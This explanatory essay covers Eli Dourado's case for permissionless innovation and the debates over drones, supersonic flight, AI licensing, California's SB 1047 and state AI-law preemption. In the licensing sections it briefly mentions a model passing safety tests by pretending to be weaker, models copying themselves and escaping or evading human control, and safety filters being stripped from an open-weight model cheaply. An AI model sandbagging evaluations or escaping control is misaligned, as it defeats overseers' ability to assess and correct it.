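# Eli Dourado on permissionless innovation and the regulation of AI

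## Who is Eli Dourado, and what is permissionless innovation?

Eli Dourado is an American economist who works on technology policy and economic growth. He has spent most of his career at policy research centres, with a period at an aircraft company in between. He now leads strategic investments at the Astera Institute, a philanthropic funder of science and technology. He mainly studies why American productivity growth slowed after about 1973, and he puts much of the blame on rules that require people to get permission before they build.

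Permissionless innovation is the principle that people may build and release new technology without prior official approval, and that harms are dealt with under the law when they appear. The opposing approach, precautionary regulation, restricts a technology until its makers show that it is safe enough. Dourado was using the phrase "permissionless innovation" about drones in 2013, and colleagues of his later applied it to AI. It is not entirely clear how much of the AI position is his, partly because of the dates of his jobs.

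### Career

Dourado studied economics and political science at Furman University and earned a doctorate in economics at George Mason University, according to his biography at the Center for Growth and Opportunity. He became a senior research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason, and directed its Technology Policy Program (from 2014 to 2017, according to the financial-data site Zonebourse). He also advised the State Department on international telecommunications and in that role, according to his staff biography at Astera, "derailed an international treaty".

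In the spring of 2017, Dourado announced in *A new adventure* that he was leaving Mercatus after five years for Boom Supersonic, a startup that wants to build a supersonic airliner. He was its first policy hire and ran its Washington office. The think tank ITIF lists Boom as his affiliation at an event in December 2018, and according to Zonebourse he left the company in 2019. By January 2020 Dourado was writing for the blog of the Center for Growth and Opportunity, a policy centre at Utah State University, and he was still a senior research fellow there three years later.

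Dourado next worked for the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit in Salt Lake City that dates its founding to 2024 and describes its work as "creating an environment for emerging technologies to grow, develop, and thrive". The Competitive Enterprise Institute names Christopher Koopman as its chief executive and co-founder. According to his TEDAI speaker biography, Koopman had previously run the Center for Growth and Opportunity, and before that had directed the same Mercatus technology programme as Dourado. Dourado had also worked at both organisations. On its website, the Abundance Institute promises to shape public policy before emerging technologies go mainstream and to move popular opinion from pessimism to optimism. It gives AI as an example of a conversation that should have started ten years earlier.

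Dourado was briefly the Abundance Institute's chief economist. City Journal (2024), a policy magazine, gave him that title in an interview published on December 5, 2024. In *How we get to an abundant future*, published on June 25, 2025, Dourado (2025) wrote that he had joined Astera, whose staff page lists the institute among his former employers. He therefore left between those dates. The "about" page on his own website still gives the old title, so readers could easily think he still holds the job.

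Neil Chilson, the Abundance Institute's head of AI policy, produced most of its positions on AI, and several of them came out after Dourado had left. Working there did not make Dourado a co-author of the earlier ones. In its advice to the federal government on the AI Action Plan, the Abundance Institute (2025) cited his 2023 essay "Heretical thoughts on AI" in a footnote about the benefits of AI. The citation is slightly odd, since the essay's subtitle is "What if AI changes everything except the economy?" The footnote is not evidence that Dourado shares the same document's complaint about a "patchwork" of state laws.

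### Politics

In a City Journal interview, Dourado called himself "generally libertarian" and "very pragmatic", and said that he had grown less dogmatic with age. He is wary of public spending on libertarian grounds, arguing that taxation takes people's money by force, so the state should tax somewhat less or at least get good results. He accepts that government will keep funding research, but complains that the money insulates scientists from the work of turning a discovery into a product.

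Dourado measures progress by total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from each combined unit of labour and capital. He prefers it to gross domestic product (GDP) because a country could raise GDP without making progress, for example by having everyone work twice as many hours.

In January 2023, Dourado took questions on the Progress Forum, a discussion site for people interested in economic and technological progress. He does not think any account of political authority survives the standard objections, but he thinks people should still give some deference to a government that mostly works, for the practical reason that life under an ineffective one is unpleasant. He wrote that his own recommendations seldom concern the overall size of the state. He wants government to "succeed by its own lights", which often means removing obstacles it has created for itself, and he thinks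 this makes both Democrats and Republicans willing to listen to him.

Dourado deliberately looks for dull policy changes, small enough that most people need never think about them. For example, he wanted geothermal drillers to get the same exemption from detailed environmental review that oil and gas drillers have. Ideally, such a change is a provision that "someone could slip into a bill unnoticed". He doubts that the public will ever demand rapid progress, because people feel losses more keenly than gains, and he called for "an elite conspiracy to elevate humanity". The phrase is playful, but he does think that agreement among elites is enough for a good deal of policy change.

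### The phrase, and Dourado's use of it

In April 2013 Dourado and his Mercatus colleagues Brito and Thierer submitted a comment, *Unmanned Aircraft System Test Site Program*, asking the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to drop the privacy requirements it had proposed for drone test sites. Congress had told the agency to open American airspace to commercial drones by September 2015, starting with six of these sites. The three took the phrase "permissionless innovation" from Vint Cerf, one of the engineers behind the internet, who had credited it for the internet's economic benefits. They argued that airspace, like the internet, was a platform whose uses nobody could predict. As a warning, they quoted a 1982 student handbook for ARPAnet, the internet's forerunner, which said that sending email for commercial profit was antisocial and illegal.

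The same day, Dourado used the phrase in the title of a blog post for the Technology Liberation Front, *Making Airspace Available for Permissionless Innovation* (2013). It appears again in the Mercatus Center's summary of a 2015 comment in which he, Ryan Hagemann and Adam Thierer argued against proposed limits on flying small drones at night or over bystanders.

Dourado used the phrase "permissionless innovation" early on, but these uses all concern drones and date from his Mercatus years. No text has turned up in which he applies it to AI. The closest he comes is an answer from the 2023 question session, where someone asked him to imagine instant breakthroughs that included nanotechnology and "benevolent AI". He replied that nanotechnology would be a "born free" industry, since he thought no agency existed to regulate it, and that it would advance quickly. He then added, "Benevolent AI too."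 This is weak evidence that he supports permissionless AI, because he was predicting the speed of progress in a hypothetical that assumed the AI was harmless.

The drone comment objects to "ex ante barriers", a term central to the argument over permission. Ex ante rules apply before an activity begins, while ex post rules punish harm or require compensation for it after it occurs. Driving has both kinds of rules. A learner must pass a test before driving alone, and a driver who hits somebody faces a fine or a lawsuit.

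The FAA's privacy requirements were ex ante, meaning that they applied before anyone had been harmed. Site operators would have needed privacy policies informed by general principles about notice, choice and access to data. Brito and his co-authors imagined an estate agent who photographs a house by drone and catches some passers-by in the picture, and asked whether the agent must warn each of them beforehand, let them opt out and give them copies. They preferred to rely on existing law, such as trespass, lawsuits for invasion of privacy and state "peeping Tom" statutes. The example makes the FAA's approach look silly. A drone that hovers outside a bedroom window and flies off would be a harder case for relying on existing law, because the victim has to identify a defendant to get a remedy afterwards.

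### Thierer's formulation

Thierer, then a senior research fellow at Mercatus, turned the phrase into a general doctrine. He does not claim to have coined it and has not been able to find out who did. In *Permissionless Innovation*, the expanded edition of a 2014 book, Thierer (2016) asks whether the creators of a new technology must get approval from public officials before they develop and deploy it, which he calls the "permission question". He answers that experimentation "should generally be permitted by default", and that society can deal with problems if they develop.

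He contrasts this with the precautionary principle, which he defines as the belief that the law should curtail or disallow an innovation until its developers can prove that it will cause no harm to individuals, groups, cultural norms, existing laws or traditions. This is an opponent's definition, and hardly any invention could meet the standard it sets. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a milder version, often summed up as "better safe than sorry", in which society should take measures against a possible harm even when it is uncertain whether the harm will occur. Its example is asbestos. Regulators often disregarded the danger because it had not been scientifically proven, and by the time it was, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

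The two positions differ mostly in who bears the burden of proof. Precaution requires the maker to show that a product is safe enough, while permissionless innovation requires objectors to show that it is dangerous. When the evidence is good, both can easily lead to the same verdict. When nobody knows whether the product is safe, precaution keeps it off the market and permissionless innovation allows it.

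Thierer's default has an exception that matters a great deal for AI. Innovation should go ahead unless someone can make a "compelling case" that an invention "will bring serious harm to society". He says the doctrine is "not an absolutist position" and accepts that some precaution may sometimes be necessary, if a rigorous comparison of benefits and costs supports it in each instance. In a section added to the 2016 edition, he reserves precaution for harms that are tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. In Technology Liberation Front's *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017), he asks for evidence of "concrete potential harm" rather than fear of worst-case hypotheticals. The 2013 drone comment had set a higher bar, requiring clear evidence of harm that was actual and "not merely hypothesized". Taken literally, the 2013 test would rule out any new restriction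 until somebody was hurt, while the later wording would allow one based on a well-supported prediction of harm.

In the 2017 essay, Thierer acknowledged that the idea is loosely defined. Many people who invoke it, he wrote, mean little more than "don't rush to regulate", and few want to abolish any law or agency. He conceded that precaution comes in many forms, some less rigid than its critics suggest, and that neither camp has a widely shared definition of technological harm. He expected both camps to end up using "soft law" in practice, meaning codes of conduct and negotiated best practices that have no direct legal force.

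Mercatus applied the doctrine to AI while Dourado still worked there, but he did not write the documents. In 2016, Thierer and Castillo responded to a White House request for comments on AI by urging "prudence, patience" and permissionless innovation. In August 2017, four months after Dourado moved to Boom, Thierer, Castillo O'Sullivan and Russell (2017) made a fuller statement in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, repeating the default and its exception nearly word for word. They opposed proposals for a federal AI agency that would certify systems as safe. Their model was the Clinton administration's 1997 framework for electronic commerce, which said that the private sector should lead.

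Their most concrete argument is about the harm caused by delay. Citing an earlier Mercatus estimate, they wrote that if regulation slowed the arrival of driverless cars by 5 percent, an additional 15,500 people would die on American roads over 31 years, and that a 25 percent delay would lead to 112,400 additional deaths over 40 years. These projections assume that the cars are safer than human drivers, which a precautionary regulator would want shown first. Still, they are right that delays can also kill people, and those deaths are harder to count.

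The paper also allows for closer oversight of software that police and courts use to predict crime or guide sentences, because the state is involved and not because of the technology itself. The authors wrongly expected most AI of the next few decades to remain "weak and highly specialized", but general-purpose language models were in wide use within about six years. Their case for patience rested partly on that forecast.

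### Kinds of rule

Under a licensing regime, developing or releasing a product is illegal without a government licence. Dourado's standard example is nuclear power. SpaceX began work on its Starship rocket with a crude test vehicle that looked like a water tower. Dourado told City Journal that nobody could build a similarly rough reactor in the desert for $5 million in three months, because they would first need a full licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

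A harm-specific rule limits a defined injury, such as noise or fraud, without restricting the technology itself. Dourado's example is supersonic flight. American law bans civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land without special authorisation, however quiet they are. Dourado would replace this speed limit with a limit on how loud the sonic boom may be. The noise limit could still be an ex ante rule, if aircraft had to meet it before entering service. Dourado objects mainly to what the speed limit restricts, rather than when it applies.

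In AI policy, a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so its maker cannot easily recall it after release.

The remaining terms concern whether states or the federal government make the rules. Federal preemption means that federal law replaces state law on the same subject. A moratorium, in this debate, is a temporary bar on states passing or enforcing certain laws. It need not replace them with federal rules, so a moratorium on state AI laws could leave a subject with no AI-specific law while it lasted, although general law on fraud or negligence might still apply.

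## What is Dourado's case against requiring permission first, and does it apply to AI?

### Slow growth and its causes

Dourado's case against requiring permission starts with slow productivity growth. He told City Journal that American total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from the same labour and capital, grew by about 2% a year from roughly 1920 to 1973 and has grown much more slowly since, except between 1995 and 2005. He put growth in the first three and a half years of the Biden administration at a little over half a percent a year. TFP doubles in about 35 years at 2% annual growth, but takes nearly 140 years at half a percent.

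He blames much of the slowdown on obstacles that Americans have put in their own way. In housing, for example, builders need no new technology to make cities denser, but policy stops them. He thinks this contradicts economists' old view that research produces ideas and ideas produce growth.

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, Dourado applied this reasoning to AI in his essay "Heretical thoughts on AI". He argued that better software would leave the worst bottlenecks in housing, energy, transport and health in place. Developers might use AI to design an apartment block, for example, but they would still be bound by the zoning code. He had once expected the internet to end estate agents' dominance of house sales, and it did not. Unless people did the "grueling, messy, human work" of politics, he expected machine learning to show up everywhere except in the productivity statistics,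 as the economist Robert Solow had said of computers in 1987.

Health fits the argument least well. Dourado cited an estimate that the cost of a clinical trial had risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, but he blamed most of the rise on dysfunction in the industry, which is a wider complaint than overregulation. He gave a clearer example in his Progress Forum answers at the end of that month. A smartwatch that roughly measures blood sugar would be useful to healthy people, but a diabetic might misuse it by injecting insulin based on a bad reading, which Dourado granted "could be bad". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore restricts such devices, even when they carry disclaimers.

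The industry he did expect AI to change was media, which makes up perhaps 2% of world GDP. An industry's productivity growth raises productivity in the whole economy by roughly that growth multiplied by the industry's share of the economy. Doubling the productivity of all media would therefore produce a one-time gain of about 2%, equal to one year's growth at the old rate. The estimate assumes that AI mainly affects media, which looked more reasonable in early 2023 than it does now.

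Peter McCluskey made a more basic objection in the LessWrong discussion *Heretical Thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado*. He agreed that better technology alone does not guarantee faster growth, but pointed out that many growth models predict an explosion if capital can replace labour. He thought that if the semiconductor industry grew 30% a year, it could become the main driver of faster growth by about 2040, even if Dourado's four sectors stayed stagnant. *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, an essay published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, takes a position between the two, arguing that automating intelligence could well speed up growth but that "weak links" would probably slow the acceleration. People have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are nowhere near 100 million times more productive. This supports Dourado's view that bottlenecks limit growth,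 but not his view of what causes them, since a weak link could just as easily be a task that machines do badly as a permit requirement.

Recent American productivity figures are inconclusive. According to The Geek Way's *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson thinks the 2025 data show the start of a "harvest phase", in which earlier investment in AI begins to pay off. His colleague Daniel Rock thinks any effect now visible comes from the machine learning of the 2010s, because generative AI is too new to show up in the data.

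Output per hour is labour productivity, though, and Dourado's forecast was about TFP. Leaving aside changes in workers' skills, the two are related like this:

growth in output per hour ≈ TFP growth + (capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour)

Capital's share of income is about a third. For example, if output per hour rises by 2.1% in a year when companies buy so many chips and data centres that capital per hour grows by 3%, the extra capital accounts for about one percentage point of the rise, and TFP grows by only about 1.1%. The two measures are most likely to diverge during an investment boom, so Dourado could still be right about TFP in a year of decent labour productivity growth. McCluskey's dates have not arrived yet either.

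### Trial and error

Dourado told City Journal that SpaceX's engineers come from the same university programmes as everyone else's, and that the company differs in its habit of building, testing and building again. Starhopper, the crude vehicle with which SpaceX began testing Starship, did little more than lift off, drift sideways and land. About five years later, the company caught a returning Starship booster in the arms of its launch tower. A cheap test reactor would likewise produce data for a licence application, if its builder did not need the licence first.

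The comparison is good, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because SpaceX also needs permission, in the form of launch licences from the FAA. Its passengers sign a waiver accepting the danger. Permission has so far been easy enough to get in rocketry, though Dourado worries that the agency will not keep up once Starship flies several times a day. He also called it a hard question why other rocket companies do not iterate in the same way. They work under the same law, so the law cannot be the whole explanation.

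Dourado thinks restrictive rules accumulate because people are loss averse. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by acting selfishly, although all would be better off if they cooperated. Laws and norms can get people to cooperate. Loss aversion, he thinks, leads societies to solve more of the dilemmas where cooperation prevents something bad than of those where it makes "something great happen".

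Dourado offered this theory in a quick forum answer, without data. If he is right, there are probably too many precautionary rules overall, but the theory doesn't show which ones to repeal. It is also weakest for permanent losses. People who miss a gain can usually try for it again later, so it may be sensible to worry more about a loss that nobody can undo.

### Supersonic flight

Supersonic flight is the case Dourado has worked out in most detail. The FAA barred civil aircraft from breaking the sound barrier over land in 1973 because the sonic booms of Concorde and other early aircraft were so loud. In *Make America Boom Again*, Dourado and Hammond (2016) proposed replacing the ban with a daytime limit of 85 to 90 A-weighted decibels, a scale adjusted to human hearing. They compared this limit to the noise standards for lawnmowers and blenders, and said it could be lower at night.

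The ban also makes trial and error harder. Dourado says an aircraft programme becomes exponentially more complex as the aircraft gets heavier, so a new company should start small. But few people would buy or charter a small jet that can fly supersonic only over the ocean. Boom, his former employer, is therefore attempting an airliner for 60 to 70 passengers, one of the hardest engineering projects there is. He thinks an attainable noise limit would attract investors and might lead Boom to switch to a smaller plane.

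In the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Congress should legalize supersonic flight*, Dourado noted that airliners now fly more slowly than the Boeing 707 did in 1958. He thought supersonic travel might be routine by now if the US had never banned it over land. That is hard to show, because airlines retired Concorde even though it was free to fly supersonic over the Atlantic.

The government has since moved toward Dourado's position. President Trump issued an executive order on supersonic flight in June 2025, and on July 2, 2026 the FAA proposed replacing the ban with an interim noise standard, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*. The ban remains in force until a final rule takes effect. The agency also plans a second rule on take-off and landing noise and hopes to finish both by mid-2027, according to AVweb's *FAA Proposes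 New Rules For Civil Supersonic Flight*.

The FAA's proposed limit is 0.11 pounds per square foot of extra air pressure at the ground. The Competitive Enterprise Institute gives a measurement of 1.94 for Concorde, nearly eighteen times as much. Dourado and Hammond used a different unit, so their number can't be compared directly with the FAA's.

The Department of Transportation says that aircraft meeting the standard would no longer need a special authorisation for each operation. But according to Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, an operator must first show the FAA by "measurement, modeling, or other methods" that its booms will stay under the limit, and the agency may attach conditions. Dourado's favourite reform, as the FAA has drafted it, is therefore an ex ante rule. Unlike the old ban, it specifies what companies have to prove, but they still have to prove it before they fly.

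### Should AI need a licence?

Dourado has said little about how any of this applies to AI. No statement by him on AI licensing or broad state AI bills has turned up, though he posts often on Twitter and may have discussed them there. On his website, he says he is still a fellow of the Abundance Institute, but he does not necessarily share its positions on AI.

His "born free" remark is no substitute, because he was answering a question about an AI already assumed to be benevolent, and a licensing authority would want to find out whether it was. In the same question, he had to choose between the breakthroughs and ideal policy. He chose the breakthroughs, adding that ideal policy was worth perhaps ten years of research or more.

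Another questioner asked whether governments should prepare policy for new technologies in advance. Dourado replied that "clown policies" hold back productivity all the time and that this is not unique to AI. In August 2025, he was still discussing why AI might not fix productivity by itself, according to the notes for The Generalist's podcast episode *Reviving Forgotten Technologies* (2025). His complaint is about the rules in industries that AI might improve. He would probably dislike an AI licence modelled on the nuclear one, though this is an inference.

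Dourado's economics also weakens one of the standard arguments against licensing, that delay sacrifices growth. If zoning boards and drug regulators will block most of AI's benefits anyway, then delaying AI by a year reduces growth by less than AI enthusiasts think. He does not seem to have addressed this tension.

The licensing proposal became prominent in May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate committee for a new agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* reported that he wanted safety standards aimed at dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself and escape. The psychologist Gary Marcus asked for a safety review like the FDA's for drugs. IBM's Christina Montgomery preferred to regulate how people use AI in high-stakes areas such as hiring and medicine,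 which is the proposal closest to a noise limit.

Anderljung and Korinek (2024), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, gave a fuller defence. They wanted developers of the riskiest models to make a "safety case", an evidence-backed argument to a regulator that the system does not pose unacceptable risks. They put the burden on companies because the stakes are high and the companies know much more about the technology. Developers would need a licence to deploy these models, and potentially to develop them. They complained that constructing an apartment building gets more public oversight than building a frontier model. Dourado might well reply that apartment buildings get too much oversight.

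Critics replied that licences protect whoever already has one. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) who oversaw more than three million licences to use the airwaves found that they had come to serve the licence holders' business interests. He also expected "pirate AI", because free open-weight models would make unlicensed AI about as easy as illegal radio. The FCC once traced an illegal station to a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. Anderljung and Korinek accept that their rules could concentrate the market. They would subsidise smaller developers and use antitrust law against abuses, and they expect the rules to apply to only a handful of rich companies.

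Setting the threshold for licensing is also difficult. Understanding AI complained that nobody had explained how licensing would work, and that a model good enough at deception could pass its safety test by pretending to be weaker than it was. Anderljung and Korinek suggest starting with the computing power used in training, such as the 10^26 operations in President Biden's 2023 executive order. They admit that computing power is only a proxy for capability, and capability only a proxy for risk, so the threshold would have to change. That makes it hard for companies to plan.

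By Dourado's reactor argument, licensing would also mean lost experiments, though how many depends heavily on what the licence covers. Requiring a licence to develop a model is like the nuclear rule, because it stops the experiment itself. Requiring one only to deploy a model lets the company keep building and testing in private, but developers learn a lot after release. Anderljung and Korinek note that GPT-3 had been widely available to researchers for nine months before anyone discovered how much better it did when told to think step by step. They use this to show that dangerous abilities can go unnoticed, but it also supports Dourado's view of trial and error, since outside users found what the developer had missed.

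In June 2026 the United States got something like a licensing system without passing a licensing law. An executive order of June 2 set up a framework for developers to voluntarily submit unreleased models for assessment of their cyber capabilities, according to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. Ten days later the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models, and by the end of the month OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was awaiting government approval, according to Lee's (2026) *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* objected that the White House had neither specific authority to block a model nor concrete thresholds for doing so, and blamed the lack of proper regulation. Whatever freedom developers had to release models without permission was short-lived, and they now faced the vague thresholds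 that critics of licensing had feared.

### Harm that is hard to measure or undo

A noise limit works because the harm is easy to measure. A microphone picks up the boom, and the noise stops once the aircraft has gone. Dourado says 70 years of research have established what people will tolerate.

Some AI harms are similar enough to sonic booms to be regulated by their effects. Fraud and discrimination are illegal whatever tool the offender uses, and a Brookings paper by a former FCC chairman proposes extending this approach with standards for the effects of AI. The model is the FCC's treatment of Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that had to meet limits on its radio emissions regardless of its design. This is close to Dourado's thinking about sonic booms, although the paper also calls for a new federal agency to enforce the standards.

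Nobody has a unit like the decibel for the harms that worry Anderljung and Korinek most, such as help with biological weapons or a model evading human control. A regulator could test for warning signs, but the tests would measure what a model might enable rather than an injury. Reversal is also harder. Anderljung and Korinek cite a study in which researchers removed the safety filters from one of Meta's open-weight models for less than $200, and Meta could not recall the copies. Dourado's smartwatch is a better comparison than his aircraft because the same product helps most users and endangers a few, although a bad glucose reading mainly hurts the wearer rather than other people.

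Rules applied after the fact also depend on somebody noticing the harm. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that serious incidents can go unreported. Its examples are a May 2026 incident at RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal, both of which came to light only later. A duty to report incidents would help without requiring anyone to get permission first.

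Rapid AI progress may be a problem both for permissionless innovation and for requiring permission first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that if AI begins to accelerate its own development, there will be no time for "slow trial and error". Waiting for harm to appear would then be reckless. But a slow regulator would also struggle to keep up, and Dourado expects the FDA to take several years to approve even a cure for cancer.

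## What does the Abundance Institute want done about state AI laws?

The Abundance Institute wants Congress to override most state laws written specifically for AI and to set a light national standard instead. States could still enforce laws that apply to everybody, such as those against fraud. Chilson, its head of AI policy, has argued for this since 2024 in filings, testimony, articles and joint letters.

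Chilson's March 2025 comment on the federal AI Action Plan and his April 2025 testimony to a House subcommittee both carry a disclaimer that the views are only his own. An article he published in April 2026 has no such disclaimer. The best evidence of the institute's own position is two letters to Congress, from January and March 2026, which Chilson and the other signatories signed on behalf of their organisations. Dourado, who had left the institute by June 2025, signed neither.

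### Filings and testimony

In March 2024, Chilson and his colleague Logan Whitehair defended open-weight models in a comment to the federal National Telecommunications and Information Administration. Chilson repeated the argument in his April 2025 testimony, *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape*. He said that a small company can build on an open model without paying to train its own, and that if everyone has a good model, companies have to compete on other things, such as applications and proprietary data. He concluded that restrictions on open models would harm competition. These benefits are all economic, and in the testimony he did not weigh them against the risk that somebody misuses a model its maker cannot recall.

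Chilson returned to the subject at another House hearing, on June 30, 2026. A congressman asked how China had got ahead in open-source AI, and Chilson answered that the Chinese "had no alternative" because they could not keep up with America's closed frontier models, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *CMT Subcommittee Holds Legislative Hearing on American Economic Competitiveness* (2026). One bill considered at the hearing would direct the Commerce Department to support American open models. It passed the subcommittee on September 1, according to the office of its sponsor, Rep. Gabe Evans (2026).

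Chilson and Smith set out the fullest plan for dealing with state laws in their *Comment on Request for Information* (2025), the filing on the AI Action Plan that cited Dourado's essay. They asked the president to declare that the country would have a single regulatory regime for AI, and that it would be "light touch, permissionless, and innovator-led". Dourado had applied the same idea to drones in 2013.

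Chilson and Smith wanted federal agencies to explain which AI laws would make a state lose federal money, including grants for broadband and semiconductors. They wanted projects in states with friendlier AI laws to get federal permits sooner. They also wanted the attorney general to back private lawsuits under the dormant commerce clause, a constitutional doctrine that stops states from discriminating against or unduly burdening interstate trade even when Congress has passed no law on the subject.

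They suggested three kinds of federal law as well:

- A "negative liability" law would limit what developers of general-purpose models owe for damage that other people cause with them.
- A safe harbour would exempt developers from other state and federal requirements if they followed a short set of practices.
- A "right to compute" would require governments to show a compelling reason before restricting the private use of computers.

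Less than three weeks later, Chilson asked Congress for all three in his testimony, along with preemption, clearer liability rules and the release of federal data for training AI.

These requests rest on the theory that an AI model is general-purpose software that poses no inherent risk to consumers until somebody applies it, so the law should regulate uses. Chilson and Smith praise New York's law on deepfakes, which targets the people who make and spread harmful images rather than the companies that build image generators. This approach works when a person is to blame, but less well when a model does damage that no user intended, because the developer may then be the only one who could have prevented it.

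### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks from AI, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and help with biological weapons. It covered only models that cost over $100 million to train, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* adds a second threshold of 10^26 computing operations during training, and says any company doing business in California would have had to comply.

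The bill would have required developers to test their models for the ability to cause critical harm and to put safeguards in place. Before training a model, they would also have needed the ability to shut it down completely, according to Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*. They would have submitted their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if models under their control caused harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). These were mostly ex ante rules, but the bill did not set up a licensing regime, since developers would not have needed official approval to release a model.

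Chilson and four colleagues at the institute were among the 228 people who signed *Open Letter: Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, which warned that the bill would stifle open-source development. Dourado's name is not on the list. Chilson separately argued that companies would have to guess what courts would later consider reasonable care, and that the safest guess would be to do what everyone else was doing. He said a company that tried a new approach to safety would risk enormous liability, so the result would be a safety "monoculture".

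This objection is clever, but it also applies to ordinary negligence law, which Chilson wants to keep. Negligence law, like SB 1047, requires reasonable care and leaves courts to decide afterwards what that was. If fear of lawsuits would freeze safety practices under the bill, it should also freeze them to some extent without it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, for a different reason. He questioned whether regulation should be based on a model's cost and computing power rather than its actual risks. He warned in the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so a law aimed at the largest ones could give the public "a false sense of security". The institute got the veto it wanted, but Newsom's reasoning could just as well support a broader bill.

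Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and that the governor's office could have said so while there was still time to amend it. He argued that companies' voluntary safety commitments are unenforceable. With Congress paralysed, he said, the veto left developers of extremely powerful technology with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, added that catastrophic threats might arrive quickly. Wiener's claim that there were no binding restrictions is too strong if it includes general law, which already covered fraud and negligence but did not require anyone to test a frontier model before releasing it.

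### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado went further than California and passed a broad AI law in 2024. It covers AI used in important decisions about jobs, health care, education and housing. Chilson ridiculed its definitions in a passage that the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) quotes. He pointed out that under the act, calculators and spellcheckers do not count as AI unless they become "a substantial factor in making a consequential decision".

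The clause is less absurd than he makes it sound, because the act is about how people make decisions, and a crude scoring formula can turn away tenants unfairly even if nobody would call it intelligent. Still, the state's own task force agreed that "substantial factor" and "consequential decision" needed clarifying, according to TechFreedom's *Please Pause and Improve Colorado's AI Law (SB 24-205)* (2025), a letter that Chilson, Adam Thierer and others sent to Colorado's leaders in August 2025. The signatories asked the state to narrow the act and delay it from February 2026 to August 2027. They expected the act to create recurring paperwork for everyday, low-risk tools, and said that existing law already protects consumers in most cases.

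The signatories eventually got much of what they wanted. In May 2026 the legislature passed a bill that repealed significant parts of the act and delayed the rest again, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group. EPIC also reported that Governor Jared Polis had indicated he would sign the bill.

Colorado's act regulates uses of AI instead of models, which is roughly what Chilson and Smith recommend, so the institute's objection cannot only be that states regulate at the wrong stage. Taylor Barkley, the institute's director of public policy, gave another reason in an article with Edward Longe of the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank. In *AI Regulation's State-by-State Chaos Shows the Need for Federal Leadership*, Longe and Barkley (2025) argue that states should rely on technology-neutral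 laws, which treat the same injury the same way whether or not AI caused it.

### The argument for preemption

The institute's case for preemption begins with the number of state AI bills. Chilson and Smith counted more than 700 by the end of February 2025, and Longe and Barkley counted over 1,000, from 45 states, by July.

Chilson (2026) wrote in *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy* that a model trained in one state is deployed in all of them. Its developer would therefore have to follow every state's rules. Large companies can afford the lawyers this requires, but startups often cannot. In his 2025 testimony, Chilson cited the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that established companies often use their political influence to get rules that keep competitors out.

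The last step is that a developer might follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, because building a separate model for that state may not be practical. Voters in the other 49 states would then live under rules their own representatives never passed. Longe and Barkley used California's SB 1047 as their example, noting that most major AI companies have their headquarters there.

The number of bills is the weakest part of this argument, because companies do not have to comply with bills that fail. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) replied that very few of the bills had passed, and that many of those that had were procedural or supported AI development.

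The argument about costs also conflicts with the one about the strictest state. If the strictest state sets the national standard, companies mostly have one set of rules to follow, even if it is a demanding one. For example, if one state requires companies to report a serious incident within 15 days and another within three, a company that always reports within three days satisfies both. Chilson says a patchwork would make it impossible for any company to comply with fifty regimes at once, but that would be true only if the rules contradicted each other, and he gives no example of a contradiction. SB 1047 also wouldn't have affected many startups, since few can spend $100 million on training a model. The cost argument applies better to Colorado's act, which covers ordinary employers.

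The point about democracy is stronger, but it applies to many other state laws. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although most of the farms affected are in other states. Differences between state laws alone have seldom made Congress step in. Longe and Barkley cite data privacy as a warning, saying companies spend billions of dollars on conflicting state requirements. Yet Congress had not replaced those state laws when they wrote.

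Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), the January letter that Chilson and others signed, called preemption a "well-established legal tool". There is also a precedent for a temporary ban. In 1998 Congress barred new state taxes on internet access for three years. It kept extending the ban and made it permanent in 2016, so a temporary ban on state AI laws may not stay temporary either.

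### What states would keep

The institute would leave states some authority over AI. In his April 2026 article, Chilson endorsed the White House's plan to let states enforce generally applicable laws, control zoning for AI infrastructure such as data centres, and decide how their own agencies use AI. The March 2026 letter, which Independent Women (2026) published, also supports state enforcement of laws that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud. Longe and Barkley add discrimination and privacy violations to the harms that states could still prosecute.

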